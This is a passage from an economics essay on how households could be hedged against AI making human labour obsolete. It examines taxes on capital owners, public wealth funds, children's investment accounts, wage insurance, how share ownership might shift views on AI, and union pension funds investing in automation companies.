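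Real households have a vote rather than a veto, and their country may be unable to stop AI if other countries carry on. But the model offers a reason why people who expect AI to go well might still vote against it, and why giving them a claim on the gains could change their minds.

### Whether the government could tax the winners

The natural remedy is for the government to tax the winners and compensate everyone else. Economists usually worry that taxing and spending on this scale would waste a lot of money, but Chen finds that the waste matters much less if the economy grows enough.

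Suppose AI raises total consumption tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, but the household's falls from 70 to 35. The owners consume the other 965. A 30% tax takes 290 from them. The paper assumes that 27% of this is lost to fraud, administration and other waste, which leaves 211 for the household. Its consumption rises to 246, or 3.5 times its starting level, instead of halving.

The calculation assumes that the government can collect the tax. The next table relaxes that assumption for both the tenfold boom and the smaller leap in the blocking example. The household starts with 70 in each case.

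| Share of owners' consumption that the government can tax | Household after a tenfold boom | Household after a 50% boom |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 246 | 74 |
| Half | 141 | 63 |
| A fifth | 77 | 57 |
| None | 35 | 52.5 |

In the tenfold boom, the household gets back to 70 even if five-sixths of the owners' consumption escapes the tax. After the smaller leap, it ends up poorer if more than about a fifth escapes. The tax therefore works less reliably in a modest boom, because workers still lose out but the country isn't rich enough to make up for much untaxed consumption.

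Some of the money would probably escape tax. The owners in the model consume everything they receive, but real owners might reinvest most of it in chips and power stations, which a consumption tax would miss. An income tax would miss much of it too, because most countries don't tax a rise in a company's value until the owner sells. Owners can also move abroad. The hardest case is a country whose workers lose their pay to AI from abroad. Germany, for example, can tax German shareholders but would find it much harder to tax the founders of a Californian company.

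Owners might also use their wealth to block the tax. Barnett and colleagues think this is unlikely. They argue that campaign spending has little effect on how people vote, and that the rich would have abolished progressive taxes long ago if they had the power to. Over the past century, public social spending in developed countries has grown from less than 10% of GDP to between 15% and 35%.

That record is encouraging, but governments built it while they needed people to work and pay taxes. Institutional Investor quotes Dario Amodei's worry that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage from the economic value they create. After labour obsolescence, people would still have votes, but a strike would achieve nothing. Barnett and colleagues also calculate that a tenfold rise in GDP could pay every American adult more than $150,000 a year in Social Security from age 18. Tax revenue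 would have to grow as fast as GDP, which would not happen under a system that relies on taxing wages unless Congress redesigned it.

A tax on the winners would also reduce the value of private hedges. In the capital boom, the 55-year-old's $270,000 of shares gain $540,000. A 30% tax would reduce that gain to $378,000, slightly less than the $389,000 of human capital the household lost. Transfers could make up the difference, so on balance the household would hardly notice the tax. But a household that had sacrificed for years to build its shares might feel cheated if one that had saved nothing received the same payment.

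### Public substitutes for a private hedge

Chen suggests that governments act now to design transfers that a leap in AI would trigger. It should be easier to agree on them before the leap, when nobody knows who will own the winning companies, than afterwards, when the owners will know exactly what the transfers would cost them.

Governments already run small schemes of this kind. When a state's unemployment is high enough, America's Extended Benefits programme adds up to 13 weeks of unemployment insurance, or 20 in some states, without a new vote in Congress. For a household that receives $1,500 a month, 13 weeks is worth about $4,500. A scheme for AI could use labour's share of national income as its trigger, or the proportion of adults in work, as in Hanson's proposed asset. But lawmakers could repeal the scheme, and would be most tempted to when it became expensive.

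**Public wealth funds.** Norway has invested its oil revenue in a fund worth roughly $2 trillion, or about $360,000 for each of its 5.6 million people. Around 70% of the money is in shares worldwide. The government's guideline is to spend about 3% of the fund each year, which is now nearly $11,000 a person.

If the Norwegian fund's shares tripled in value and its other assets kept theirs, it would be worth about $860,000 a person, and 3% of that would be $26,000. For a couple, the increase would be about $30,000 a year, nearly two-thirds of the $48,000 that each of our households would lose. This probably makes Norwegians the best-hedged people in the world. In a double loss, the yearly sum would fall to about $9,300 a person.

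Most countries could not copy this quickly. A fund of the same size per person would cost the United States about $120 trillion, more than its stock market is worth. Alaska's oil fund has more than $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident, but paid residents only $1,000 each in 2025. The state's legislators decide how much to pay out and how much to spend on public services, so even a publicly owned fund doesn't guarantee anyone an income.

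**Capital accounts for children.** In July 2026 the United States launched Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The government puts in $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and the money goes into funds of American shares. Michael and Susan Dell have pledged $6.25 billion to give $250 each to about 25 million other children.

At a return of 4% after inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,000 by the child's 18th birthday. If shares also tripled, it would be about $6,000, or roughly five weeks of our households' pay. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and one that added the full amount every year would build up about $130,000. The accounts may therefore widen the gap between children whose parents can save and those whose parents can't. The 30-year-old is too old to qualify.

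The accounts are still useful because they already give millions of families a stake that a later Congress could add to. But the present sums are far too small to hedge against labour obsolescence.

The United States used to run a wage insurance scheme for some workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. If they took a new job that paid less, the government covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years. The scheme has taken no new groups of workers since its authorisation lapsed in 2022.

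Wage insurance would help an accountant who had to take a job at $45,000 instead of $60,000, and could be worth reviving for the job losses that Sanzenbacher found among older workers. It wouldn't help much if AI made human labour obsolete, because it pays only people who find another job. A broader scheme could pay everyone when average wages fell. Somebody other than workers would have to pay the premiums, which in practice would mean taxing capital.

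A public fund and a tax therefore protect people against different risks. A fund already owns its shares, so it doesn't have to collect anything from the winners. But it would miss companies that are still private or not yet founded, which is how a double loss could happen. A tax can reach those companies if they are in the country and the government has the power to make them pay. To cover both collapses, a country would need both a fund and a tax.

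### Whether owning shares would make people favour AI

If governments don't fill the gap, workers have good reason to press for AI to be delayed. A collapse tomorrow would cost the 30-year-old $896,000 of human capital, compared with about $506,000 in today's money if it came ten years later. A ten-year delay is worth about $390,000 to that household, which is nearly eight times its savings and far more than any hedge it can afford would pay. Delay also has drawbacks, such as later cures for diseases, which matter most to people who are already old or ill.

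Shareholders might pull in the other direction. The best evidence that owning shares changes political views comes from an experiment on a very different subject. *Valuing Peace* (2019), by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, describes an experiment in which they gave more than 1,300 Israelis stakes in Israeli or Palestinian assets before the 2015 election. They chose the recipients at random, gave each about $50 or $100 in assets, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. Recipients became a few percentage points more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process.

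Because the choice was random, the shares probably caused the change. The sums were too small for anyone to vote differently just to protect them, and Jha and Shayo conclude that trading made people more aware of the economic risks of conflict. A worker who starts following the stock market might likewise come to see AI as a source of growth. But peace was good for both the shares and the economy that paid people's wages, whereas AI that made labour obsolete could raise share prices and destroy pay, so watching the market might just as easily show a worker how much other people stand to gain.

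Few households would come to favour full automation out of self-interest alone. The table applies Chen's score, with a gamma of 5, to total wealth instead of spending. It treats the capital boom and the double loss as equally likely and sets ordinary growth at −1.

| Household | Capital boom | Double loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, all savings in shares | down 68% | down 77% | below −200 |
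| Aged 55, 45% in shares | up 14% | down 41% | −4.4 |
| Retired, half in shares, no need of Social Security | up 100% | down 10% | −0.8 |
| Retired, half of wealth in Social Security, the rest as above | up 10% | down 45% | −5.8 |

Only the wealthy retiree does better than −1. The last row assumes that Congress lets Social Security fall to a fifth of its promised level after wages collapse. If Congress guaranteed the benefits instead, many more retirees would have reason to welcome AI.

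This points to a conflict between generations as well as between rich and poor. Families headed by someone aged 75 or older are now the wealthiest age group in America, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), and they no longer have wages to lose. Older Americans also vote at higher rates than young ones. However, they have children and grandchildren, and few people vote by working out what would most benefit their investments.

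Recent polls are at least consistent with such a divide. Institutional Investor cites an NBC survey in which unfavourable views of AI exceeded favourable ones by 44 percentage points among voters aged 18 to 34. The same article cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their area, nearly half of them strongly, and a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 71% feared permanent job losses.

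None of this proves that a lack of hedges causes the hostility. People also oppose data centres because of noise and electricity bills, and a voter can fear for jobs without wanting AI to slow down. The article doesn't break down any of these results by wealth. A better test would be to survey people on how many shares they own and whether they want to slow AI, then compare shareholders with non-shareholders of the same age, income and occupation.

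If opponents won limits on data centres, the limits would help workers and hurt shareholders. A household that owned AI shares as a hedge would lose money on them, as many did in November 2026, but its pay would be safer. Pension funds face a harder trade-off, because American public funds have up to $707 billion in AI-related companies, and a law that protected their members' jobs could leave the funds with a shortfall.

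Money might not be enough to win people over. Hills (2026), in *The AI jobs crisis is a retirement crisis arriving decades early*, argues that people who have built their lives around their work will suffer even if nobody goes hungry. He cites a Swedish study which found that people who had based their self-worth on success at work were more likely to show signs of depression after they retired. Most retirees expected to stop working and often chose when, so losing a career to AI at 40 could be harder. A hedge can replace pay but not the sense of purpose people get from work, so some voters may want to keep their jobs however generous the compensation is.

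### Union money in companies that replace workers

Angelo Calvello, a pension trustee and Institutional Investor columnist, asked the investment chief of a union pension fund whether he had decided against backing companies that aim to replace workers. Calvello's examples were Mechanize, Mercor and Artisan, whose slogan is "Stop Hiring Humans". The investment chief, whom the column doesn't identify, first worried about the fund's reputation, then said, "We're slitting our workers' throats with their own capital."

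Calvello argues that such investments harm members twice, because AI takes their jobs and then the fund loses their contributions. He thinks trustees should decide now whether to make new commitments, since funds often can't get out of private investments they already made. He has no doubt that union plans own some of these companies through private equity and venture capital, but he doesn't say how much they have invested.

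American law limits how far trustees can go to protect members' jobs. In private-sector plans, they must act solely in the interest of members and for the exclusive purpose of providing benefits and covering reasonable costs. In *Fifth Third Bancorp v. Dudenhoeffer*, a 2014 case about employees' shares in their own company, the Supreme Court read "benefits" to mean financial benefits such as retirement income. A trustee who accepted lower returns to save members' jobs would therefore have a weak legal defence. State laws govern public-sector plans and usually impose similar duties.

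Calvello replies that he isn't asking funds to accept lower returns. He cites the Service Employees International Union's policy that its members' pension money be managed "in a manner consistent with their long-term economic interests", though that wording could support either side. Calvello's point about lost contributions fits the law better than an appeal to save jobs, because it concerns the fund's ability to pay pensions.

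Yet a stake in private AI companies is also the hardest hedge for workers to buy. Suppose a fund has 100,000 members and, like the 55-year-old, each would lose $389,000 of human capital if pay collapsed. Their losses would total $38.9 billion. If the fund can invest $100 million in AI companies and that stake would grow tenfold in the collapse, the $900 million gain would cover only 2.3% of the members' loss.

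Refusing to invest would be better for members only if it made the collapse at least 2.3% less likely, for example by lowering the chance from 25% to 24.4%. One fund can't do that by withholding $100 million, because other investors would take its place. All the union funds together might have some effect on young companies that struggle to raise money, but they would have much less effect on the largest companies, which can raise it almost anywhere.

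The calculation overstates what members can expect to gain from the investment, because most start-ups fail, private funds charge high fees, and in a defined benefit plan members gain only if the return secures or raises their pensions. Trustees have a sound legal basis for rejecting these companies as too risky. They would find it harder to justify rejecting them to stop automation, unless they could show that doing so would stop it.

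Members' interests also differ. Electricians and builders may earn good money building data centres for a year or two, but each finished building employs 20 to 50 people, according to a Harvard Gazette investigation that Calvello cites. A fund for construction workers could reasonably invest in a project that a fund for office cleaners would avoid.

Besides refusing to invest, large funds can make their investments conditional on how a company treats its workers, or use their shareholder votes to support longer notice of layoffs and a share of the gains for displaced staff. Unions tried to use their pension money against hostile employers and offshoring in the 1970s and 1980s, and Calvello describes the results as mixed at best. Shareholders have less influence over a founder who controls most of the votes than they had over a factory owner who needed their capital.
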